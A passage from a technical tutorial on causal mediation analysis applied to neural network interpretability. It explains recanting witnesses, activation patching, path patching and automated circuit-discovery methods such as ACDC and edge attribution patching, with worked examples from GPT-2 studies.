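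Miles objects that these effects can be nonzero when nobody has an indirect effect. Suppose that half of all patients take aspirin only when on the drug, but never recover. The other half never take aspirin, but would recover if they did. The drug changes no one's recovery through aspirin. But if C does not distinguish the two halves, a random half of all patients take aspirin under G(a), including half of those who respond to it, so a quarter of all patients recover. Under G(a′), nobody takes aspirin, so nobody recovers. The randomised indirect effect is therefore 1/4.

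Miles proves that the same error can occur even when the data identify the randomised effect. Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen expect it only in "extremely unusual settings", because it requires the people whose mediator responds to the treatment to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that some overlap between these groups rules out this error, but the randomised effect can still have the wrong sign.

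The same distinction applies to networks. Replacing an activation with its value on a randomly chosen prompt gives an outcome of the form Y(a, G(a′)), while replacing it with its value on the clean prompt's counterfactual gives Y(a, M(a′)).

### Why a recanting witness blocks identification

Pearl's assumption of independent errors is enough to identify some path-specific effects but not others. A variable W is a recanting witness if the effect subgraph g contains a path from the input to W and a path from W to the outcome, and W also has a path to the outcome that is not entirely in g. Pneumonia was a recanting witness in the AZT example. Avin and colleagues prove that if there is a recanting witness, no set of experiments can identify the path-specific effect. If there is none and the errors are independent, experiments can identify it.

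Suppose that W affects Y both directly and through another variable, V. The chosen path is A → W → V → Y, so the direct connection W → Y carries its a′ value. The probability that the outcome is y is then

Σ P(Y(w, v) = y) × P(V(w*) = v) × P(W(a′) = w, W(a) = w*),

where the sum runs over all values of w, w* and v. Experiments can supply the first two factors. The third is a joint distribution, which describes how often the same patient would have W = w under a′ and W = w* under a. Experiments give the distribution of W under each treatment separately, but not how the values pair up within patients. Independent errors do not help, because W(a) and W(a′) share the same error term.

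Avin and colleagues prove this with two models, each containing three equally common types of patient.

| Type | W(a′) in model 1 | W(a) in model 1 | W(a′) in model 2 | W(a) in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, W is 1 for two thirds of patients under a′ and for one third under a. V copies W, and Y is 1 if W is 1, if V is 1, or if a fair coin lands heads. Every experiment therefore gives the same results in the two models.

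The path-specific effect requires Y to receive W(a′) directly and W(a) through V. In model 1, one of these is always 1, so Y is always 1. In model 2, both are 0 for type 3, so Y is 1 with probability 5/6. Since Y(a′) is also 1 with probability 5/6 in both models, the path-specific effect is 1/6 in model 1 and zero in model 2, and no experiment could show whether the effect exists.

Ordinary direct and indirect effects can have a recanting witness too. If the treatment affects some variable L, which in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome, then

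Y(a, M(a′)) = Y(a, L(a), M(a′, L(a′))).

The outcome receives L(a), while the mediator receives L(a′). Linear models are an exception to the general result because the average effect in these models depends only on the separate averages of L(a) and L(a′).

### Running both prompts through a network

With a neural network, researchers can run the counterfactual prompt, save M(a′), and then run the clean prompt with the saved value in place of M. The output is Y(a, M(a′)). The first run leaves the weights unchanged and doesn't affect the second except through the saved value, so this is the crossover trial without carryover that Robins and Greenland described. Researchers can therefore compute the effect for each pair of prompts without assuming cross-world independence or using the mediation formula. The mixed outcome also has a clear meaning here, because it is the output of a computation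 that someone has run.

A recanting witness doesn't prevent identification inside a network either. A researcher can run both prompts and observe W(a) and W(a′) for the same pair, and repeating this over many pairs gives their joint distribution. If the two models in the table were networks, a researcher could tell them apart after a few pairs, because W changes in every pair in model 1 but only in a third of pairs in model 2.

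Some work on networks nevertheless adopts the assumptions made for populations. *CausalPrune* (2026), which presents a method for discarding unneeded tokens in vision-language models, assumes cross-world independence and derives the mediation formula, which it describes as computable "without any interventions". But the formula requires positivity, which fails in a deterministic network unless M(a′) equals M(a). A fixed prompt a always produces the activation M(a), so ordinary runs on a never show what the output would be with a different activation M(a′). The simplest way to find out is to insert M(a′) and run the network.

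Direct computation has two requirements. The first is the ability to read and replace activations. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies cannot compute Y(a, M(a′)).

The second applies when the computation involves random sampling, such as when a language model writes out its reasoning one sampled token at a time before answering. Andrews and Didelez stress that structural causal models assume a variable has the same error term in every counterfactual. In a network, the random numbers used for sampling are the error terms, so every run in a comparison must use the same seed. Suppose that W in the table depended on sampled tokens, with the three types standing for three random numbers. If each run used fresh random numbers, W(a) and W(a′) would both be 0 with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Y would then be 1 with probability 8/9 in both models, whereas the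 correct values are 1 and 5/6. The rule that turns random numbers into tokens also matters, because two rules can give every token the same probability but pair the tokens differently across prompts. These problems don't arise when the outcome is a logit difference on a fixed prompt, because computing it involves no sampling.

### The recanting witness in the residual stream

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the bypass gives transformers a recanting witness for every mediator. They therefore suspect that the total indirect effect, which most studies measure, does not isolate a component's own contribution.

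They are almost entirely right about the graph. To produce Y(a, M(a′)), the stream below the component must have its a′ value where it feeds the component and its a value where it bypasses the component, as L does in the equation above. The exceptions are attention heads in the first layer, which read only the embedded prompt. If we treat the embedding as the input, the blocked connections all start at the input, so there is no recanting witness.

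The effect may still be computable. Avin and colleagues' theorem applies when researchers know the results of separate experiments but cannot observe the same individual under both treatments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues can observe both, and their first proposition relies on this. It derives a component's pure indirect, total indirect and pure direct effects from four outputs: Y(a), Y(a′), Y(a, M(a′)) and Y(a′, M(a)). Every quantity in the proposition can therefore be computed despite the recanting witness.

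The proposition does establish that pure effects fail to sum to the total effect in transformers, but this problem is separate from the recanting witness, and either can occur without the other. The earlier example with the interaction term 3AM has no recanting witness, but its pure effects do not sum to the total effect. Now suppose W = A, M = W and Y = W + 2M. W is a recanting witness for the effect through M because it also affects Y directly. Yet when A changes from 0 to 1, the pure direct effect of 1 and the pure indirect effect of 2 sum to the total effect of 3.

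When researchers can copy activations between runs, the only remaining problem is that the effect through a component and the effect through the paths that bypass it may not add up to the total effect. Later layers combine the component's output with the bypass nonlinearly, so the discrepancy remains even when researchers know every activation exactly. Each effect still has a definite value, but "the component's share of the effect" is ambiguous. Researchers can measure the discrepancy as an interaction between the component and its bypass.

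### Choices that computation leaves open

Researchers still have to choose the mediators, and computing more counterfactuals does not always single out one circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 forum post, compares subcircuits of a toy network by swapping activations between two runs, both inside and outside each subcircuit. One set of nodes scored best, but different choices of connections among those nodes all scored the same.

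Researchers also choose the prompts. Generalizing from an average over some pairs of prompts to other prompts requires ordinary statistical inference, even with access to the activations.

The baseline matters because Y(a, M(a′)) requires the activation from a particular counterfactual prompt. Substituting zero or an average activation gives Y(a, m) for some fixed value m. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces the average activation over prompts, so using it does not define a pure indirect effect.

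Finally, researchers have to choose a direction, which determines whether they measure the pure or the total indirect effect. Neither is the only indirect effect, even with perfect access to the network.

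## Activation patching as an indirect effect

Activation patching is the standard way to measure an indirect effect in a neural network. A researcher saves an activation while the network processes one prompt, inserts it while the network processes another, and measures how the output changes. Other names for this technique are interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing.

### The procedure

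Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that matter for this answer, one can take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt a and "The Louvre is in" as the counterfactual prompt a′. The outcome Y is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The experiment then has five steps:

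1. Run the model on a, save its activations and record the output.
2. Do the same for a′.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but replace one component's activation with the value saved from the other prompt. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the output with that of the same prompt without the replacement.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component of interest.

Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately in one direction takes two ordinary runs and 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. If the researcher replaces activations at individual token positions, the two prompts must line up token by token.

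Each run produces an outcome of the form Y(prompt, mediator). In an ordinary run, the prompt and the mediator simply agree.

| Run | Prompt | Inserted activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | None | Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)) |
| Counterfactual | a′ | None | Y(a′) = Y(a′, M(a′)) |
| Denoising | a′ | M(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Noising | a | M(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) |

Denoising inserts a clean activation into the counterfactual run, and the comparison in step 4 gives the pure indirect effect:

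Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Noising inserts a counterfactual activation into the clean run and gives the total indirect effect:

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

In the earlier example with M = A and Y = A + 2M + 3AM, denoising gives 2 and noising gives 5.

Both effects cover every route from the component to the output, because the later layers respond to the inserted value. The inserted value also reflects what the earlier layers computed on the prompt it came from. A large effect therefore shows that the relevant information passes through the component, but the network may have computed that information much earlier.

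### The choice of clean prompt

The researcher chooses which prompt to call clean. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both ordinary sentences with correct answers, so the Louvre prompt could equally well be the clean one. As the definitions showed, swapping the two labels turns each pure effect into the negative of the corresponding total effect, and vice versa. In the numerical example, the swap changes denoising from 2 to −5 and noising from 5 to −2.

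In practice, the change of sign often disappears because researchers usually score the clean prompt's answer. Someone whose clean prompt is about the Louvre would measure "Paris" minus "Rome", which reverses the sign a second time. Two researchers could then run the same experiment and get the same positive number, but one would call it a total indirect effect and the other a pure indirect effect. Readers can tell which effect was measured only if the study reports which prompt was clean.

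In their study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, Lieberum and colleagues sampled two multiple-choice questions with different correct letters and called one the "original" prompt and the other the "intervention" prompt. They inserted activations from the intervention prompt into the original run and measured the change in the logit of the intervention prompt's answer. This is denoising if the intervention prompt is clean and noising if the original prompt is clean. They call the result a "total effect", meaning a component's whole effect on the output, whereas in mediation analysis the total effect is that of the input. The sign of an effect can also be defined inconsistently. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the normal output minus the patched output, but subtract in the opposite order in their diagram.

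Some designs force denoising and noising to agree on average, even if the pure and total indirect effects differ for every pair of prompts. This happens when a study uses every pair in both orders and always scores the clean answer against the other one, because each patched run then counts once as denoising and once as noising.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's direct and indirect effects to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to about 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

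To measure an indirect effect, Vig and colleagues ran the "nurse" prompt with a mediator's value from the "man" prompt:

Y(nurse, M(man)) / Y(nurse) − 1.

If "man" is a and "nurse" is a′, this is the pure indirect effect divided by Y(a′), in keeping with Pearl's definition. But the behaviour under study is the stereotyped answer, which occurs on the "nurse" prompt. If we treat that prompt as the clean one, so that "nurse" is a, the same experiment is noising, and it gives the negative of the total indirect effect, divided by Y(a).

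This experiment used two kinds of mediator. The first was neurons at the position of the profession word, in 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, replacing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them. The second was the attention weights of individual heads, in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". For these, the experiment changed "she" to "he" and compared the probabilities of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical ending. Ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of all of them.

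Vig and colleagues concluded that gender bias is sparse, with a few components accounting for most of it, but also found that many of the remaining heads and neurons reduce the effect. Ten heads can therefore match the effect of the full set partly because the contributions of the other 134 cancel out.

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to roughly the total effect, which they called surprising in such a nonlinear model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, arguing that changing one pronoun moves the activations so little that the pure and total indirect effects hardly differ. These two indirect effects do not always agree, though. On a gender-bias task taken from Vig and colleagues, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by the two effects had a correlation of only 0.603.

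### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to investigate where a model stores facts. They took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They created the second input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of using a different sentence. They then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured the probability of the correct answer. This is denoising with the noised input as a′, and the resulting change in probability is a pure indirect effect.

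The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. When Meng and colleagues restored states while holding the MLPs at their noised values, the states in the lowest layers lost their effect. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

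The figures for MLPs and attention come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together. Meng and colleagues report in an appendix that restoring a single layer generally had a negligible effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared restoring several MLPs jointly with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. The joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the summed peak, so it reflects the whole group of layers and cannot be attributed to the layer at its centre. They also found that the peak was much weaker when they swapped the subject for another instead of adding noise.

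Meng and colleagues supported their proposal by editing the weights of a single middle-layer MLP, which changed the model's answers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such edits work best where patching finds the largest effects, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could recall. At layer 6, the default layer for editing, the correlation between the patching effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8%.

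Edits achieved an average of more than 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last. A successful edit in a middle layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because editing almost any other tested layer would have worked too. The patching measurements still show which activations carried information about the answer on those prompts, but a layer may be able to write a new answer into the residual stream even if it did not supply the original one.

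### What each direction supports

Denoising tests whether restoring a component is enough to bring back the behaviour when everything else stays counterfactual, while noising tests whether the clean run depends on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines it with "Peace" and raises the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words.

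Denoising the head does not restore "Prize", because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Denoising the neuron restores it even though the head is still processing random words, because the neuron's saved activation already includes the effect of the head's output on the clean prompt. The neuron's clean output is therefore enough to produce the answer, but the neuron may have needed the head to produce that output. Noising either the head or the neuron removes the answer, which shows that the clean run depends on both.

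A small effect is harder to interpret under both denoising and noising. A component that works only together with another may show no effect under denoising, and one with a substitute may show none under noising. Components that do the same thing on both prompts show no effect under either. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians. It will miss components that establish that the answer is a country, even if the model needs them to answer, because their activations barely change between the prompts.

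### How the metric changes the effects

The effects also depend on how one measures the output. Suppose that a model chooses between only two tokens and that its logit difference is −4 on the counterfactual prompt. Giving the mediator its clean value adds 2, and giving the bypass its clean value adds 4, whatever the other is doing. The four outcomes are then

- Y(a′) = −4
- Y(a′, M(a)) = −2
- Y(a, M(a′)) = 0
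- Y(a) = 2.

The corresponding probabilities of the correct token are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The table compares the effects on these two metrics with the effects on the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The effects on the ratio are proportional changes, as in the gender-bias study.

| Metric | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Pure direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
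| Probability | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Ratio, relative to Y(a′) | 6.4 | 348.8 | 53.6 | 402.4 |

When effects are measured in logits, noising and denoising agree, and the pure effects add up to the total effect. For the same network measured in probability, the total indirect effect is almost four times the pure indirect effect, and the pure effects add up to 0.58, while the total effect is 0.86. Whether a component interacts with the rest of the network therefore depends partly on the metric, and effects that add up in probability will generally not add up in logits.

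Vig and colleagues also found that replacing all the neurons in GPT-2 small together had an effect of 112.3, while the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but a gap this large could arise even if the neurons' contributions to the logit difference simply added up. This is because they measured a ratio, and contributions that add in logits multiply in a ratio. An effect of 112.3 multiplies the ratio by 113.3, which corresponds to a change of about 4.7 in the logit difference. If many neurons each supplied a tiny part of that change, their separate effects on the ratio would also sum to about 4.7.

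The metric can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment with swapped subjects and compared the effects at the last token of the subject's name with those at its middle tokens. The last token's effects were 4.33 times as large as the middle tokens' when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured the logit difference.

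Measuring probability can also hide harmful components. When Zhang and Nanda denoised heads in the IOI task, the correct name started with an average probability of 0.03, so patching a head could not lower it by more than that on average. Patching head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads. Both negative name movers stood out when they measured the logit difference instead.

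Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is nearly a sum of separate contributions from each component, whereas the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The logit difference can also mislead. On the Louvre prompt, the model strongly favours "Paris", so a replacement that merely damages the model may lower the logit of "Paris" and look like a partial recovery of "Rome". Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

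Many studies report a normalised share, which for denoising is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect. It is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean output. For a single pair of prompts, dividing by the total effect does not change which effects add up. In the example, the mediator's share in logits is 2/6, or 33%, under both denoising and noising. Its share in probability is 12% under denoising and 44% under noising.

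Another choice is how to average shares over many pairs. Suppose the pure indirect effect is 1 out of a total effect of 4 for one pair, and 0.5 out of 0.5 for another. The shares are 25% and 100%, which average to 62.5%, but dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 33%. Averaging the shares gives both pairs equal weight, even though swapping the prompts changes the output much less in the second pair. The average is also undefined if any pair has a total effect of zero.

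## Path patching as a path-specific effect

Activation patching cannot test a claim about a path. One such claim is that head 8.6, an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit, influences the answer through the name movers' queries. Noising the head lowers the logit difference, but the new value enters the residual stream, where every later component can read it, including the name movers, the negative name movers, the later MLPs and the matrix that computes the logits. The fall in the logit difference therefore combines the head's effects through all of these components.

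Path patching sends an activation's new value only to chosen receivers, while every other component that reads the activation gets the old value. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the IOI circuit. The name now covers several experiments. Barez and colleagues use it for patching a single connection. *APP* (2025) ranks path patching among the most widely used techniques for circuit discovery, but applies the name to studies that replaced whole activations. Readers therefore have to check which connections a study changed.

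### Senders and receivers

In Wang and colleagues' version, the sender is one attention head, h. The receivers, R, are the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt a′ and save the output of h.
2. Run it on the clean prompt a and save the outputs of all the heads.
3. Run it on a again, with h set to its a′ output and every other head frozen at its a output. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the value that each receiver would take in this run.
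4. Run it on a once more, with the receivers set to the values saved in step 3. Let everything else compute as usual, and record the output.

In the last pass, the sender again has its ordinary output for a, so the change reaches the rest of the network only through the receivers. Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route from the sender to a receiver through another head. The effect of the path is Y(a) minus the output of step 4. Wang and colleagues averaged this difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

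"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the logits. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching the name movers caused large drops in the logit difference, and patching the negative name movers caused large increases. With the name movers' queries as receivers, patching identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four together also moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John", which supports the proposed mechanism as well as the path. Using the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers then identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and using the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

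Freezing later heads can change the score even for a head that writes directly to the logits. The outputs of later name movers, including the backup and negative ones, depend on the outputs of earlier ones. Activation patching of head 9.9 includes the resulting changes in these later heads, while path patching from 9.9 to the logits excludes them.

### The effect subgraph

In Avin and colleagues' definition, the connections in the effect subgraph g respond to a change of input, while all others keep their old values. Wang and colleagues started from the clean prompt, so the definition applies to the change from a to a′. For a single receiver, g contains

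- every connection on a route from the input to h
- the connection h → R, and every route from h to R that passes only through MLPs
- every connection on a route from R to the output.

The sender passes its a′ value to R, while all other connections, including the sender's other outputs, carry their a values. This makes the sender a recanting witness, but the effect is still computable because both runs are available.

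The path-specific effect for this change is the output of step 4 minus Y(a), and the reported drop is the negative of that effect. The drop is therefore a total effect for the change from a′ to a, because it measures how much lower the output is when this path alone keeps its a′ value. The pure effect would start from the counterfactual prompt and give only this path its a value.

Recomputing the MLPs in step 3 is also a choice. Suppose that a head's output H is 1 on a and 0 on a′, that an MLP computes N = 2H, and that the receiver passes on Y = H + N. On the clean prompt, Y is 3. Patching the head lowers Y to 0 if the MLP is recomputed, a drop of 3, but only to 2 if the MLP is frozen at N = 2, a drop of 1. If the MLP instead cancelled the head's output, with N = −H, the effect would be 0 with recomputing and 1 with freezing.

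These are two estimands with different effect subgraphs. Recomputing the MLPs measures how much the head influences the receiver through paths that avoid other heads. Freezing them removes the paths through MLPs from g and measures how much the receiver depends directly on the head's own output. Wang and colleagues call the first a direct effect. Methods that score individual connections usually treat each MLP as a separate component, so their score for the same head and receiver corresponds to the second. Two studies could therefore correctly report different "direct effects" of head 9.9 on the logits.

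A single set of connections cannot describe the name-mover experiment exactly, because the three name movers sit in layers 9 and 10, with the layer 9 MLP between them. In step 3, this MLP reads the S-inhibition head's changed output and passes the result to head 10.0's query. In step 4, it reads the S-inhibition head's original output and the changed outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9, and passes the result towards the logits. The connection from the S-inhibition head to the MLP is therefore in g when the MLP's output goes to head 10.0's query, but not when it goes towards the logits. An exact description needs a separate copy of the MLP for each component that reads its output.

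### Copying the graph into a tree

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, make such copies throughout the network. Their example has two layers, f₀ and f₁, with a residual connection around each. The output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving each appearance its own name turns the network into a function of four inputs:

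G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

In the graph, this means that wherever several components read the same value, each gets its own copy of everything that computes it. The graph becomes a tree, with one copy of the input per path. Setting all four inputs to x gives the original output. To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ computes, one sets x₃ to the counterfactual prompt and the other three to the clean one:

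f₁(f₀(a′) + a) + f₀(a) + a.

The function f₀ now runs twice, and only f₁ sees the changed result.

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. These paths carry a, all the others carry a′, and the output should stay close to Y(a) if the hypothesis is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues equate the patched output with Pearl's path-specific effect of changing a to a′ along the unimportant paths, but strictly, the effect is the patched output minus Y(a). In the tree, each copy of a node feeds into only one other node, so no copy can be a recanting witness.

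The tree can also separate paths that an effect subgraph in the original network must combine. Suppose B₁ and B₂ both feed C, which feeds D₁ and D₂. A researcher might claim that only B₁ → C → D₁ and B₂ → C → D₂ matter. An effect subgraph containing these two paths also contains B₁ → C → D₂ and B₂ → C → D₁. In the tree, D₁ and D₂ take input from different copies of C, so the researcher can set all four paths independently.

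Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard explanation of induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. If a text contains "Nathan" and later "N", these heads help predict "athan". According to this explanation, a first-layer "previous-token head" marks "athan" as a token that follows "N", and a second-layer induction head finds that mark and copies the token. This implies that the only paths that matter into the induction head are from the current token to its query, from the previous-token head to its key, and from the copied token to its value.

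Each claim's score is based on how much the loss on each token changed when the supposedly unimportant paths received a different text as input. A score of 100% means no change, and 0% means as much change as when every path through the induction heads received the other text. The claim about values scored 64.1%, the one about queries 48.7%, and the one about keys about 53%, but all three together scored only 28.2%. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also tended to repeat earlier tokens regardless of context, and adding paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The standard explanation identified paths that the model uses, but left out most of what these heads do on ordinary text.

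### Paths that work only together

Even an exact measurement of every path can miss an effect. Let W = A, M = W and Y = W·M, with a = 1 and a′ = 0. One path from W goes directly to Y and the other goes through M. In the tree, Y is the product of the two paths' inputs:

| Direct path carries | Path through M carries | Y |
|---|---|---|
| a′ | a′ | 0 |
| a | a′ | 0 |
| a′ | a | 0 |
| a | a | 1 |

When the input is a′, switching either path alone to its value under a doesn't change Y, so each path has a pure effect of 0. Switching both paths together has an effect of 1. When the input is a, switching either path alone to its value under a′ lowers Y from 1 to 0, so each path has a total effect of 1, and the two total effects sum to 2.

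If instead Y = W + M − W·M, either path is enough to make Y equal 1, so each pure effect is 1 and each total effect is 0.

### The number of paths

GPT-2 small has too many paths to test each one, let alone every combination. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, and in each layer a path can go through one of the heads or bypass them through the residual connection. That gives 13 options per layer, so there are 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. At a thousand tests per second, testing each path once on a single pair of prompts would take more than 700 years.

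This count leaves out the MLPs. A path can also go through or skip the MLP in each layer, which multiplies the number by 2¹², to about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately raises it to about 2.7 × 10²², and distinguishing token positions raises it further.

A model has far fewer connections between components, or edges, than paths through them. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating queries, keys and values separately. Most automated methods therefore search for important edges and assemble a circuit from them.

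### Searching by edges

To score the edge from component i to component j, one runs the clean prompt, replaces i's output with its counterfactual value in j's input, and recomputes everything after j. This is path patching with one sender, one receiver and frozen MLPs. Its effect subgraph contains every path into i, the edge itself and every path out of j.

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, builds a circuit from such tests. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the algorithm:

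1. Start with the full graph and visit its components in order from the output to the input.
2. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time and set each to its a′ value.
3. Measure how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge at a′ permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

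In a test where GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the answer. On the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers with the logit difference and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

ACDC measures each edge's effect in a network from which it has already removed other edges. In the network with Y = W + M − W·M, removing whichever edge into Y is tested first changes nothing, so ACDC drops it. Removing the second would then lower Y to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which path remains. Scoring the two edges separately in the full network would give both a score of 0 and lose both paths.

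ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge for each batch of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this cost by estimating every edge's effect from a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the change in the output when an edge e takes its a′ value as

(e(a′) − e(a)) · ∂Y/∂e,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once.

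On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at separating the edges of circuits found by hand from other edges. But its scores were poor estimates of the patching effects, explaining only 27% of their variance on a task of completing Python docstrings. EAP's success therefore shows that it agrees with earlier circuits, but doesn't show that it measures an edge's effect accurately. Hanna and colleagues likewise found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one without reproducing the model's behaviour.

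The gradient can miss an edge's effect where the output is locally flat. If Y = min(W, ½), changing W from 1 to 0 lowers Y by ½, but the gradient at W = 1 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. The same happens to every edge when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output, which is at its minimum on the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and counterfactual inputs (integrated gradients). With the five blends they chose, the gradient of min(W, ½) is 1 at two and 0 at three, so the score is 0.4, close to the true 0.5. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, though circuits built from actual patching were sometimes better than both.

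Averaging also changes the estimand. In the network with Y = W·M, patching the edge W → Y on the clean prompt lowers Y by 1, and EAP gives exactly that. EAP-IG gives 0.6 with five steps and approaches 0.5 with more, because blending the inputs lowers M as well as W. The EAP-IG score averages the edge's influence over intermediate states of the whole network, so a difference from the patching effect is not always an approximation error.

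### From edge scores to a circuit

A finished edge circuit corresponds to a path-specific effect. Hanna and colleagues run a circuit by giving each component the sum of its inputs, where edges inside the circuit carry their current values and edges outside it carry the values saved from a′. This is Avin and colleagues' modified model, with the circuit as g. The output minus Y(a′) is the circuit's path-specific effect for the change from a′ to a, and the normalised faithfulness score is this effect divided by the total effect. ACDC evaluates its circuits with the same modified model.

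The edge-patching scores used to choose the edges measure the effect of changing a single edge while the rest of the network stays clean, but the faithfulness test sets thousands of edges to a′ at once. A circuit of high-scoring edges can therefore be unfaithful even if every score is exact. ACDC's measurements are closer to the faithfulness test because every edge it has already removed stays at a′ while it tests the next one.

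An edge score also combines the effects of all paths through the edge, so it doesn't show which routes into the edge connect with which routes out of it. In the network of B₁, B₂, C, D₁ and D₂, all four edges could have large effects whether the information runs from B₁ to D₁ or from B₁ to D₂. If an edge carries one path that raises the answer and another that lowers it, their effects can cancel, leaving a score near zero.

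*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports such cancellation in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". The 16,384 paths from that neuron through the next two layers carried large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled.

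### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths from the input to the logits. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, follows a change from one component to the next and withholds it from all other readers. For a path that runs from the input through components b and c to the logits, let e be the embedding of the prompt, and let x_b and x_c be what b and c read on the clean prompt. The changes are

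Δ₀ = e(a′) − e(a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ₀) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c).

Adding Δ_c to the clean residual stream just before the logits gives the patched output. Only c receives b's changed output, whereas edge patching would let it reach every later component. The result is the same as setting one input of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tree to a′ and the rest to a, so the score is a total effect of a single path. The method also takes little compute because only the components on the path have to run again. A second version sets Δ₀ = −e(a), which removes the path's contribution instead of replacing it.

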